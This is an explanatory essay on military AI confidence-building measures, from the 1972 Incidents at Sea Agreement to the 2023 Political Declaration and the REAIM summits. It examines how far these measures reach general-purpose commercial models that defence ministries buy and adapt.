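# Military AI confidence-building measures and their reach to general-purpose models

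## Confidence-building measures and general-purpose models

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that rival states take to lower the risk of misreading each other. Examples include notifying a neighbour of a large military exercise and setting up a hotline between two capitals. The practice developed during the Cold War. Since 2023, governments have extended it to military artificial intelligence (AI), mainly through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text the United States put forward that year, and the documents of the REAIM summits, a series of international meetings on the subject.

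These commitments concern what armed forces and defence ministries develop, buy or use. But private companies built many of the most capable models that militaries now run, and they built them to sell to all kinds of customers. The same model may summarise intelligence reports for a ministry and draft marketing copy for a private firm. A ministry can make promises about its own conduct, but it is less clear how much those promises can affect a model that someone else designed, trained and can still change. The answer depends partly on what states have historically been expected to do under CBMs.

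### What the Cold War measures did

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2021) describes arms control as agreement to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons. A confidence-building measure (CBM) leaves the weapons in place and gives the rival a better idea of what their owner is doing with them. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) draws much the same distinction. It describes CBMs as voluntary, non-binding measures that have no enforcement or verification and do not shift the balance of power.

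The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is the standard example of a confidence-building measure. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were bumping into each other, and aircraft from both sides were making threatening passes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington proposed talks in March 1968, Moscow accepted in November 1970, and the two navies' chiefs signed the agreement at the Moscow summit in 1972. Each navy agreed to stay out of the other's formations and to stop simulating attacks on the other's ships. The agreement required three to five days' notice of planned activity that might endanger shipping or aircraft. Naval attachés in the two capitals passed on information about incidents, and the parties met every year to review the record.

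Neither navy gave up any ships under the agreement. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He was not a neutral judge, but the navies kept meeting. More than 45 years after the signing, the US Navy still listed Russian intercepts of American aircraft among the topics discussed at the annual review.

Advance notice of military exercises addresses a different fear, that an army gathering for manoeuvres is really preparing to invade. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce exercises of 25,000 troops or more at least 21 days ahead. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, reports in a history for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki conference, that states announced 72 large manoeuvres between 1975 and 1986. They let foreign observers into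 47 of them, under narrow restrictions. Richter calls this limited and selective.

The Stockholm Document of 1986 went much further. It lowered the threshold for notifying other states of exercises to 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, and doubled the notice to 42 days. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The other state had 24 hours to reply and 36 to receive the inspectors, who could inspect for 48 hours, though no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. States also agreed not to hold exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless they had listed them in an annual calendar. So although CBMs generally involve no limits and no verification, there are some large exceptions.

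The current version is the Vienna Document, whose threshold for notice is down to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. It also shows how these measures fail. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) describes it as politically binding on 57 states, but records that Russia abandoned it for good from March 2022, after invading Ukraine. Horowitz and Scharre report a more mixed case on the border between India and China. Agreements there did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but both sides mostly kept to the agreed ban on firearms, which probably saved lives.

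The naval rules and the exercise notices both depend on the state owning and commanding whatever it makes promises about, which was too obvious in 1975 to need spelling out. An admiral can order a captain to keep clear, and a general staff knows how many tanks will take part in an exercise because it is sending them. Even when the two navies extended the 1972 agreement to civilian ships, in a protocol a year later, they only barred warships from menacing those ships and gave merchant captains no duties.

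Later texts also focus on military organizations. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990) in 1989, and its preamble expresses concern about incidents "between their armed forces". *Military Confidence-Building Measures*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines such measures as procedures "involving national defence organizations".

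Tanks and destroyers are also easy to tell apart from civilian goods. Distinguishability is the term for how easily an outside observer can tell a military capability from a civilian one. When it is high, a rival can check a notice against what its satellites and observers see. An article in Lawfare points out that low distinguishability makes lying easier, because the technology gives little evidence of what its owner plans to do.

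### From warships to military AI

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that CBMs could offer one model for managing the risks of military competition in AI. A few months later, Horowitz and Scharre put forward a dozen or so possible measures for examination, noting the drawbacks of each and endorsing none. They worried that armed forces would rush half-tested systems into service for fear that others would do so first, that autonomous craft would run into each other in contested waters, and that automation would gradually spread into nuclear command.

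Several need a state that owns a machine and decides where it goes. The clearest is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which takes the 1972 agreement as its model and sets rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces. Horowitz and Scharre saw a particular attraction here. A rival cannot read a drone's code, but it can watch what the drone does and judge whether it keeps to the rules. They also suggested marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, and keeping them out of some disputed areas altogether. For nuclear weapons they considered a pledge of human control over every launch decision and a ban on arming uncrewed submarines or bombers. (Missiles, which do not come back, would fall outside the ban.)

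None of these measures carries over easily to software that reads documents. A language model in an intelligence office has no flight path and no physical surface that could be marked with a stripe.

Under the proposals on testing, leaders could stress in public how much testing matters, ministries could publish their procedures for testing military AI, and governments could agree on common standards. All three rely on the military's own testing for the evidence that matters. If a company trained the model, the company holds much of that evidence, and a ministry could be fully open about its procedures while knowing little about why the model behaves as it does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, the world's foremost experts on their own products, and urges Washington to include them in its preparations for talks with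 China. Horowitz and Scharre raised a different objection, that better testing abroad would also make an adversary's weapons more reliable. A government would have to decide whether it feared more reliable weapons more than it feared accidents.

The remaining ideas are unofficial meetings between academics, which diplomats call Track II, and shared civilian research on AI safety. It hardly matters for these who owns the AI. They commit no government to anything about its forces, so they are easy to start but have limited effect. A code of conduct on how states adopt AI into military systems could cover software they buy as well as software they build, but only states would be party to it.

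Horowitz and Scharre treat AI as a general-purpose technology, comparing it to computers and the internal combustion engine, which no one can expect armies to do without. But in 2021, when they wrote, "general-purpose" described the field as a whole. Individual systems were mostly separate products for separate jobs, and they warn that these systems tend to fail "outside the narrow context of their design". Soon afterwards, companies began to sell models that were not designed for a narrow context.

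### How a company's model becomes a military one

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is an AI model trained for a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), the proceedings of a workshop convened by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group, uses the older name "foundation model". It stresses that people can adapt such a model to many uses after its initial training. One way is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to make the early ChatGPT models.

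Two of their observations matter for CBMs: most developers of these models are not governments, and it is not obvious what a model can do when its training ends. New abilities often come to light only when people test the model or deliberately try to make it misbehave. A general staff that gives notice of an exercise of 25,000 troops knows the number beforehand, but no comparable number exists for a new model until someone tests it, and later tests may reveal more abilities.

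In a hypothetical case, a company trains a language model for sale to businesses and the public. Six weeks after its release, a defence ministry adopts it to summarise intelligence reports. A year later the ministry is using it to propose targets.

| Stage | Who acts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company | It trains the model on a huge body of text, with no military customer in mind |
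| Company testing | The company, perhaps with outside testers | It looks for errors and dangerous abilities, but does not try the model on intelligence work |
| Release | The company | Customers get access under a usage policy, the terms that set out permitted and forbidden uses |
| Adoption | The ministry | In week six it acquires the model to summarise reports |
| Adaptation | The ministry or a contractor | A contractor connects the model to classified files, writes its standing instructions and may fine-tune it |
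| Use | The ministry and its forces | Analysts read the summaries; a year later, officers ask for targets |
| Update | The company, then the ministry | The company issues a new version, which may do either job better or worse |

The stages do not always come in this order. An update can send the ministry back to adaptation, and several versions may be running at once. The table still shows when control shifts between the company and the ministry. The company makes the decisions in the first three stages, before the ministry has any system to be responsible for, and it regains influence whenever it changes the model.

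The most serious change in the example happens within a single stage. Moving the model from summaries to targets might take new instructions, access to another database and a senior officer's decision. The ministry need not buy anything or move any troops, and observers abroad would see the same software licence as before. Its rival has no event of the kind that the Helsinki states learned to announce, and no hardware to photograph. The rival cannot tell whether the ministry ran new tests before the model began proposing targets or relied on a year of good summaries, and it may well assume the worst.

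### Four questions about reach

Reach, as the term is used here, means how far a measure affects a model. Four questions establish it:

- Whom does the measure bind?
- What does it cover?
- At which stage of a model's life does it apply?
- What does another state learn from it?

"Bind" applies only loosely, since many of the texts create no legal obligation. A state that publicly endorses a non-binding document risks some embarrassment if it then ignores it.

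The 1972 agreement bound two navies and covered how their ships and aircraft behaved near one another. It applied to the use stage of a warship's life cycle, long after construction. Each side learned of dangerous activity some days in advance and heard the other's account when something went wrong.

Suppose instead that the ministry in the example has publicly promised to test its military AI carefully. This is a military-scoped measure, a commitment that covers only what armed forces or defence ministries develop, buy or use. It binds the ministry but not the company. Whether it covers the model in week six depends on whether the ministry counts a summarising tool as military AI. The promise can hardly apply before the ministry adopts the model, but it could matter a great deal afterwards, especially if the ministry takes it to require new tests when the task changes. A rival gains something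 from knowing that the promise exists, but does not learn which model the ministry uses or for what.

A real text might do better than this invented one, by requiring more of ministries or by covering the companies themselves. The same four questions therefore apply to each of the seven cases below, including a set of confidence measures for AI developers, the Political Declaration, and the channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026.

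## The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI

The US State Department issued the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, the last day of the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. It set out twelve practices for armed forces that develop or use AI. Few were new. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law, traces the text to five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and to NATO principles that closely resemble them.

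Although endorsing the declaration created no legal obligations, the United States had not yet announced any endorsers by late October 2023. Michael Depp wrote in CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that the United States had been "largely speaking alone". An official of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, called the text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

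The United States revised the Declaration and sought endorsements again. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. When the U.S. State Department (2023) formally launched the new version on 13 November, it listed 45 endorsers besides the United States.

### From twelve practices to ten measures

Ten of the twelve practices became the ten measures of the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, often in softer wording. The practice of continuing discussions moved to a separate list of commitments, and the one on nuclear weapons was dropped.

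One practice on the February list called on states to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (the full list is in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*). No other practice reserved a particular task for people. Because this practice covered "informing" decisions, it might have applied to a language model that summarised early-warning reports for a president.

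The commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons predates the 2023 Declaration. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) finds it in a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote in 2022. The clause was removed from the Declaration because it was reducing support. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, explain that some states thought it legitimised nuclear weapons, since a promise about how to decide on using them assumes that some states will keep them. The objection was to the weapons themselves, so the omission is no evidence that endorsers wanted machines to make the decision. Nearly identical wording appeared in the document of the second REAIM summit in September 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and human control has since come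 up in other talks.

Other changes drew less attention. Under the February version, armed forces were to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for responsible AI; the November version omits "publish". Both versions call for auditable methods and data, but only the November version names an auditor, a state's own "relevant defense personnel". The November version also drops a provision for states to discuss how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI, which would have been a natural place to address a company in one country selling a model to another country's defence ministry. It also omits a remark that safeguards might come from AI "not intended for military use", the only reference to civilian AI in either version.

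The November text adds a warning about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily. It also adds a promise to release some information about implementation, which partly makes up for the missing "publish".

### Who has endorsed it

Support grew for a year and then levelled off. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration. In October 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, put the number at "almost 60", according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024). Palayer and Bruun give 58 for the end of December 2024, and no later published count has replaced theirs. The endorsers include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, as well as Libya and the Dominican Republic. Ukraine, Israel, New Zealand, Panama and Ethiopia joined after the relaunch.

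China has not endorsed the Declaration, although some websites list it as an endorser. In November 2023, the South China Morning Post found China "notably absent" among the endorsers, and it does not appear in later reports of new ones. The websites have probably confused the Declaration with the "joint call to action" on military AI, which 57 governments, including China, agreed on at the same summit in The Hague. Russia, which the organisers did not invite, has endorsed neither document.

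These absences matter more for a confidence-building measure than for a code of good practice. The 1972 naval agreement worked between the two fleets that were running into each other, whereas the Declaration mostly connects the United States with governments that were already unlikely to misread its intentions.

### The ten measures and the ministry's model

In the hypothetical case, a defence ministry adopts a company's language model in week six to summarise intelligence reports, and a year later uses it to propose targets. The table applies the ten measures to this case, listing them in their official order under short names.

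| Measure | What a state should do | When it takes hold in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | See that its military adopts the Declaration's principles and puts them into practice | The ministry can do this before it has any model, but the company need not |
| Law | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep its use of AI lawful, and consider how AI could better protect civilians | After adoption |
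| Senior oversight | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence uses | After adoption, and perhaps only when targeting begins |
| Bias | Take active steps to reduce unintended bias | After adoption, though much of the bias arises in training |
| Care | See that the relevant staff take appropriate care | After adoption |
| Audit | See that its defence staff can examine the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind the AI | Before adoption for the model itself; afterwards for what the ministry adds |
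| Staff training | Teach those who use or approve AI what it can and cannot do | After adoption |
| Defined use | Give the AI explicit, well-defined uses, and design and engineer it for them | After adoption for defining the use; before it for the model's design |
| Testing | Test the AI rigorously within those uses and throughout its life, and monitor AI that keeps changing | Mostly after adoption |
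| Safeguards | Be able to spot unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate the system | After adoption |

On 13 November 2023, the day of the Declaration's formal relaunch, Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks published a commentary explaining all ten of its measures (Steene and Jenks, 2023). The commentary has the same title as the Declaration. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, had helped develop the Declaration, but Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, had not.

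They note that the measure on senior oversight covers the development and deployment of high-consequence AI but not its use, which other measures deal with. This suggests a gap. When the ministry moves its model from summaries to targeting, the stakes rise sharply, but the model is already deployed and there may be little left to develop. The ministry would send the plan to a senior official if it regarded targeting as a new deployment, but could let the office in charge decide if it regarded targeting as a new use of an existing tool. The measure on law also covers use, so at least the lawyers should have a say either way.

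On bias, Steene and Jenks stress the word "unintended", because an army may want some biases. Software that screens officers for promotion, for example, might deliberately favour those with language skills. A ministry can check the model's summaries for distortions and correct some, but the company chose the model's training text. CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), an account of the first meeting of endorsing states, reports that bias was a recurring theme and that delegates worried it could lead a system to misidentify noncombatants, with deadly results.

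The measures on care and staff training depend on people the ministry employs, so they apply about as well to a purchased model as to one built in-house. They may even matter more for a purchased model, because an analyst who has read a year of good summaries is prone to automation bias when the same model starts proposing targets. Trainers are supposed to teach the model's limits, but they may not know about many that the company probably found before the ministry ever saw the model.

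### Auditable methods and data

The audit measure covers earlier stages of a model's life than any other measure in the declaration. Under this measure, states should ensure that developers of military AI use methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by" defence staff.

This is demanding but clear when a ministry builds the system itself. If a program recognises tanks in aerial photographs, an auditor can find out which photographs the engineers used, who labelled them and whether any showed tanks under snow. The company did the corresponding work on the language model before week six, without intelligence reports in mind. The auditor therefore needs the company's records, but the Declaration does not require the company to hand them over.

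The ministry could make access to those records a condition of purchase, and a large buyer might get some of what it asked for. Otherwise, it can audit what happens after purchase: the files a contractor connects to the model, the standing instructions, and any fine-tuning examples. This audit is worthwhile because these choices do a good deal to shape the finished system, but it would not reveal whether the company's original training text was full of one side's propaganda about the region the reports cover.

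A rival would not learn anything from the audit either. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that the measure is not meant to let anyone outside a state's own defence establishment examine the material. In February, a reader could still have taken "auditable" to mean auditable by others.

### Well-defined uses

A well-defined use is the specific task, with its conditions, for which a military designs, approves and tests an AI capability. Under the Declaration, military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and states should ensure that developers have designed and engineered it for those uses. A narrow system can meet both requirements, while a general-purpose model can easily have well-defined uses but has trouble meeting the requirement that it be designed and engineered for them.

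Defining a use takes little more than a careful memo, which might say that the model will summarise reports in three languages for analysts who also have the originals. Mallory Stewart, then assistant secretary of state for arms control, warned that this sounds basic but is easy to get wrong. In Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), she gave the example of lawyers whom courts had fined for filing ChatGPT-generated briefs that cited made-up cases. Her example arguably better fits the other requirement, that a system be engineered for its intended use, because the lawyers knew they wanted a legal brief but chose a tool that nobody had engineered to cite only real cases.

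The wording assumes that people decide what a system is for before they build it, but a general-purpose model is built first. The ministry can partly follow that order, since its contractor designs a summarising tool for the purpose, with its own instructions, files and restrictions. But the model inside the tool keeps its other abilities, which is why the ministry could move it to targeting so easily. An outsider could not work out what the model can do from the written definition, which records what the ministry permits.

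Steene and Jenks argue that the more vaguely a system's use is defined, the more likely the system is to have functions nobody intended. They presumably had in mind a developer working from a vague brief. A general-purpose model has functions beyond the ministry's intended use however precisely the ministry defines that use, because the company sells the model for its wide range of functions.

Even so, this measure could do more than any other to address a model's move from writing summaries to proposing targets. Proposing targets is plainly a different task, so a ministry that took the Declaration seriously would have to define a new use and then test the model for it. That would be a real check on a change that a rival cannot observe, although the rival would have to trust that the check took place.

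### Testing, updates and the off switch

Assurance is the evidence, mostly from testing and documentation, that a system will work safely in its intended use. The Declaration calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance", and Steene and Jenks read "appropriate" to mean that tests should be harder when a failure could do more harm. A summary that leaves out a paragraph may waste an analyst's morning, but a wrong target may kill people. On that reading, a model's year of good summaries is poor evidence that it is safe to use for targeting.

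Under the declaration, states should test AI "within their well-defined uses and across their entire life-cycles". Both phrases are unclear when applied to a general-purpose model. A ministry that tests only a model's summaries meets the first requirement but may know nothing about the model's other abilities. The second requirement depends on when the life cycle begins. If it begins with training, the measure covers years of work at the company that built the model, which the ministry had no way to test; if it begins with adoption, the measure excludes that work. The preamble to the first version, which the U.S. State Department published in February, applied the measures "across the life cycle". The November preamble applies them "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle", so a ministry can more easily choose the later starting point.

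Updates cause a similar problem. Under the Declaration, states should use monitoring or similar means to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded in AI that is "self-learning or continuously updating". Steene and Jenks discuss this for systems that keep learning in the field. The company's model may instead stay the same for months until the company replaces it with a new version. A cautious ministry would treat the replacement as an update and check it, which the wording allows, but the Declaration does not require the company to tell the ministry what it changed.

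The measure on safeguards fits bought software better because its wording changed. Under the February version, states were to "design and engineer" military AI so that it could detect and avoid unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate misbehaving systems. The November version instead calls for "appropriate safeguards", with the same abilities as examples, and a ministry can put safeguards around a model it had no part in designing.

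Steene and Jenks illustrate the measure with space-launch vehicles, where an automatic system can destroy a malfunctioning rocket faster than a person could react. It is easy to recognise when a rocket has left its course, but a summary missing one crucial sentence looks much like any other. The ministry can disconnect its model in seconds, but knowing when to do so is hard. Disconnecting it also becomes harder once a whole office has stopped reading the original reports.

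### What endorsing states tell one another

Beyond the ten measures, endorsing states make six further promises. They will:

- implement the measures;
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" on how they are implementing them;
- support other efforts at responsible and lawful use;
- keep talking among themselves;
- refine the measures or add new ones;
- promote the measures to the rest of the world.

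The Declaration does not oblige one state to give another any particular piece of information. Each government decides what "appropriate" means, and the Declaration sets no form or deadline for what governments release. By contrast, the Stockholm Document of 1986 set a firm threshold and deadline for announcing military exercises. An endorsing government could satisfy the Declaration's publicity clause with a web page describing its principles. It need not announce that it has adopted a model, name the company that supplied it or report a failure, and no one has a right to inspect.

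The Declaration's first plenary took place at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted it, counted 161 representatives of 60 countries, some of them attending online. Breaking Defense reported that 14 of the countries were observers that had not endorsed the Declaration. States including South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were putting its measures into practice. Pentagon staff presented their Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide they had already released in November 2023.

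The delegates also set up three working groups and divided nine of the ten measures among them. The United States and Bahrain took assurance, which covers defined uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal took accountability, which covers care, audit and staff training. Austria alone took oversight, which covers law, senior officials and bias. The remaining measure, on principles, amounts to carrying out all the others and was not assigned to a group. The difficulties with general-purpose models fall mostly to the assurance group, except for the audit, which falls to the accountability group.

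Outsiders cannot easily see what the groups have produced. Palayer and Bruun list their tasks as technical exchanges, sharing best practices and developing technical standards. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes an October 2024 side event at the United Nations that also promised expert exchanges and capacity-building. The endorsers planned a second plenary for 2025. The next year's yearbook chapter, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), covers the year's diplomacy on military AI in detail but mentions neither a plenary nor a finished standard.

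The talks were deliberately held behind closed doors. Stewart told Breaking Defense that the point was for governments to discuss their difficulties with other governments. Officials probably speak more frankly in private, but any confidence the talks create is limited to the participants, and China and Russia have not endorsed the Declaration.

### The Trump administration's position

The United States, which sponsored the Declaration, has since turned away from this kind of diplomacy. Perry World House (2026), an institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a rapid shift from global leadership under Joe Biden to a more isolationist attitude under Donald Trump. In late 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had supported a year earlier. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi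 also opposed. Explaining its vote, the United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

This could be read as an objection only to the United Nations. The Declaration is voluntary, belongs to no UN body, and descends from the Pentagon's 2020 principles, which date from Trump's first term. In November 2026, International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026) reported that Washington was opposing a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and backing voluntary guidelines instead, the approach the Declaration represents.

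But the United States also did not sign the document from the third REAIM summit in February 2026, which was outside the UN and no more binding than the Declaration. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it. Horowitz, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describes Washington as less engaged at the summit. There is no public sign that the administration has withdrawn the American endorsement of the Declaration or done much with it. Because the Declaration's process relied on American officials to convene it, it can lapse without being formally ended.

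### Coverage of general-purpose models

On a plain reading, the Declaration already covers general-purpose models. It counts a machine as AI if it can do work that would normally require human intelligence, including tasks that remain "purely in the digital realm". Steene and Jenks say that "military AI capabilities" reach "from the battlefield to the boardroom", and their list includes payroll, recruitment and the processing of intelligence. So the ministry's model counts as military AI from week six, when it only summarises reports. The promises also cover "developing, deploying, or using" AI, so they apply to a ministry that only uses a model as much as to one that built it. The text makes no exception for commercial products.

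There is also a practical argument for this reading. The Belfer Center (2025) points out that smaller states cannot afford the computing, data and skilled people needed to build a national model, and that foundation models have made it easier for their armed forces to adopt AI. If the Declaration excluded companies' models, it would exclude the most capable AI that many of its endorsers are ever likely to have. Stewart's remark about ChatGPT suggests that American officials were thinking about such models by 2024.

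It is unclear, however, who can carry out the measures. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector. A ministry cannot document training data that it never saw, and a small customer, as most endorsers would be, has little power to make a foreign company disclose it. Even full access might not be enough. At the Maryland meeting, Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, said that the most advanced models are a black box even to their developers. The company also designed the model for general use, which the ministry cannot change.

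Both arguments depend on the meaning of "capability", which the Declaration does not define. If it means the model, an endorser that adopts an ordinary commercial model falls short on audit and on defined use from the first day, and should either obtain the company's records or not buy the model. If it means the whole system that the ministry assembles, the model is only one component, much as a warship contains engines that the navy did not design. The ministry can then define the system's use, audit its own additions, test the result and switch it off.

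The second meaning is more plausible. The measures call for "appropriate" steps at "relevant" stages, and it seems unlikely that 58 governments meant to rule out most commercial AI for their armed forces without mentioning it. But this reading makes the audit measure much weaker, because a ministry could fully comply with the Declaration while knowing only what the company chose to tell it about the model's training.

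## The REAIM summits and the United Nations talks

REAIM stands for Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. The Netherlands started the summits in 2023 and now leads the process with South Korea. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the Dutch wanted governments to discuss more than autonomous weapons and to include companies and researchers in the discussion. Each of the three summits so far has ended with a non-binding document. One might expect REAIM to do better than the Political Declaration, which leaves each ministry to get what it needs from its supplier on its own, because REAIM has included companies from the start.

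### The Hague and Seoul

The first summit met in The Hague in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its Call to Action warns that armed forces that adopt AI too slowly may end up at a disadvantage, and that those that adopt it before enough research and testing may cause unintended harm. It calls on states to write national strategies and principles and to exchange lessons on reducing the risks. It also calls on companies to support responsible use, but sets them no specific task.

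The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced the more specific Blueprint for Action. It covers risk assessments, human control, confidence-building measures, and ways to keep AI from helping terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction. It also contains the commitment on human control over nuclear weapons that the United States had dropped from the Political Declaration. It mentions companies mainly as one of the groups that states should involve in the discussion.

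RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that both the United States and China endorsed the Call to Action but only the United States endorsed the Blueprint. (The Reuters report that Dawn carried leaves China out of both, which is right for Seoul but not for The Hague.)

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
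|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 at the summit | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 on a later list | No | No |

### Who endorsed the Pathways to Action

The third summit was due in the second half of 2025 but was held on 4 and 5 February 2026 in A Coruña, Spain. On the closing day, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed its document, the Pathways to Action. RSIS counted 40 by 26 February, and a later, undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. About ten governments therefore joined after the summit, but the total is still well below the Seoul summit's.

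Most of the 45 countries are European. Three of them (Britain, France and Pakistan) have nuclear weapons, and Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine are also on the list. The United States and China are not, which makes this the first REAIM document with neither country on its list.

Observers have offered several explanations for the drop in support. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly. RSIS mentions worsening relations between Washington and Beijing, the possible annexation of Greenland, the war in Ukraine and disputes over regulating large technology companies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which each government wants responsible limits but fears binding itself while its adversaries press ahead. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised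 on the process, thought some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

Some people blamed competition from the UN, which had taken up military AI in 2024. RSIS finds this misleading, since the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions. Transatlantic relations would explain the American absence better than the Chinese one, because China had already declined to endorse the Seoul document. Just Security judges that Washington has not turned against REAIM as firmly as against the UN, although Washington has suspended work on its own Political Declaration.

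The absence of the United States and China from the endorsers matters a great deal for general-purpose models, because American and Chinese companies train most of the frontier ones. Among the endorsers, France has Mistral, and the United Kingdom has the headquarters of Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company. The endorsing governments' promise to engage with their own industries therefore mostly covers companies that did not build the frontier models.

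RSIS also doubted whether there would be a fourth summit, since A Coruña ended without any mention of one. It argued that the choice of host would show how much political will the middle powers had left, and that a future summit should work on putting limits into practice instead of writing another document. In June 2026, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced in Geneva on behalf of the defence minister that Kenya would host the fourth summit, according to Etyang (2026), in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*. It will take place in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, according to TechArena (2026).

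### Testing under the Pathways to Action

The recommendations in REAIM's 2026 text are an invitation to "all stakeholders, as applicable", including industry. Read literally, they invite companies as well as ministries to test their AI thoroughly and keep records of it, which goes further than anything in the Political Declaration. But only states endorsed the text, and "as applicable" allows any reader to conclude that a given recommendation does not apply to them.

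The main recommendation on testing calls for "robust testing, evaluation, validation and verification". Under this recommendation, states should write these requirements into their policies, doctrines and procurement processes. They should also link all systems to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated".

The Pathways document's wording on use suits a purchased model much better than the matching words in the Political Declaration. The Declaration calls for military AI that developers designed and engineered for its use, but under the Pathways document it is enough to test the system for that use, whoever does the testing. The ministry in the running example can run that test itself, with its own reports and analysts. When officers ask the model for targets a year later, targeting is not a validated use until the ministry has tested the model on it.

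The reference to procurement is useful too, since a ministry has the most influence over a company before signing a contract. It can refuse to buy until it sees the company's own test results, or insist on notice before the model changes. Governments appear to be thinking about this. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports on regional consultations that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held in 2025, which covered procurement among other subjects. UNIDIR (2026) says the report has figures on how buyers rank assurance for different military AI capabilities.

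Other recommendations are harder to apply to general-purpose models. One is that military personnel should take an active part in developing and testing AI. They can do so when a contractor connects a model to classified files, but by then the company that built the model has finished training it. Another is that states should protect their data against poisoning, the planting of false or malicious material in the examples from which a model learns. A ministry can guard the files it adds, but it has no control over the billions of web pages the company has already used for training.

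States should "consider" risk assessments before they deploy a system, and update them as systems, operational environments and threats change. If the company replaces its model with a new version, the system has plainly changed, so this recommendation covers updates more clearly than the Political Declaration does. It is weaker on a change of task. When the ministry moves from summaries to targets, the software, the operational environment and the threat may all stay the same. A ministry following the list exactly could therefore keep its old assessment, though the recommendation on testing would still apply.

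A separate recommendation covers decision-support systems, which give information or advice to decision-makers. These systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". This applies to both of the ministry's uses of the model, whoever built it. The degree of human involvement may vary with the function, the risks and human factors such as fatigue. The ministry should therefore demand more of an officer who approves a target than of an analyst who skims a summary, and it can do so without the company's help.

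### What states would tell one another

Unlike the Political Declaration, the Pathways document has a paragraph on confidence-building measures under that name. States are to undertake them voluntarily, to reduce the risk of misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation. The paragraph suggests that they:

- share "appropriate information" on national policies, oversight arrangements and methods for legal review and risk assessment, where national security allows;
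- hold joint seminars, workshops and table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis;
- look into visits to facilities or centres of excellence;
- consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

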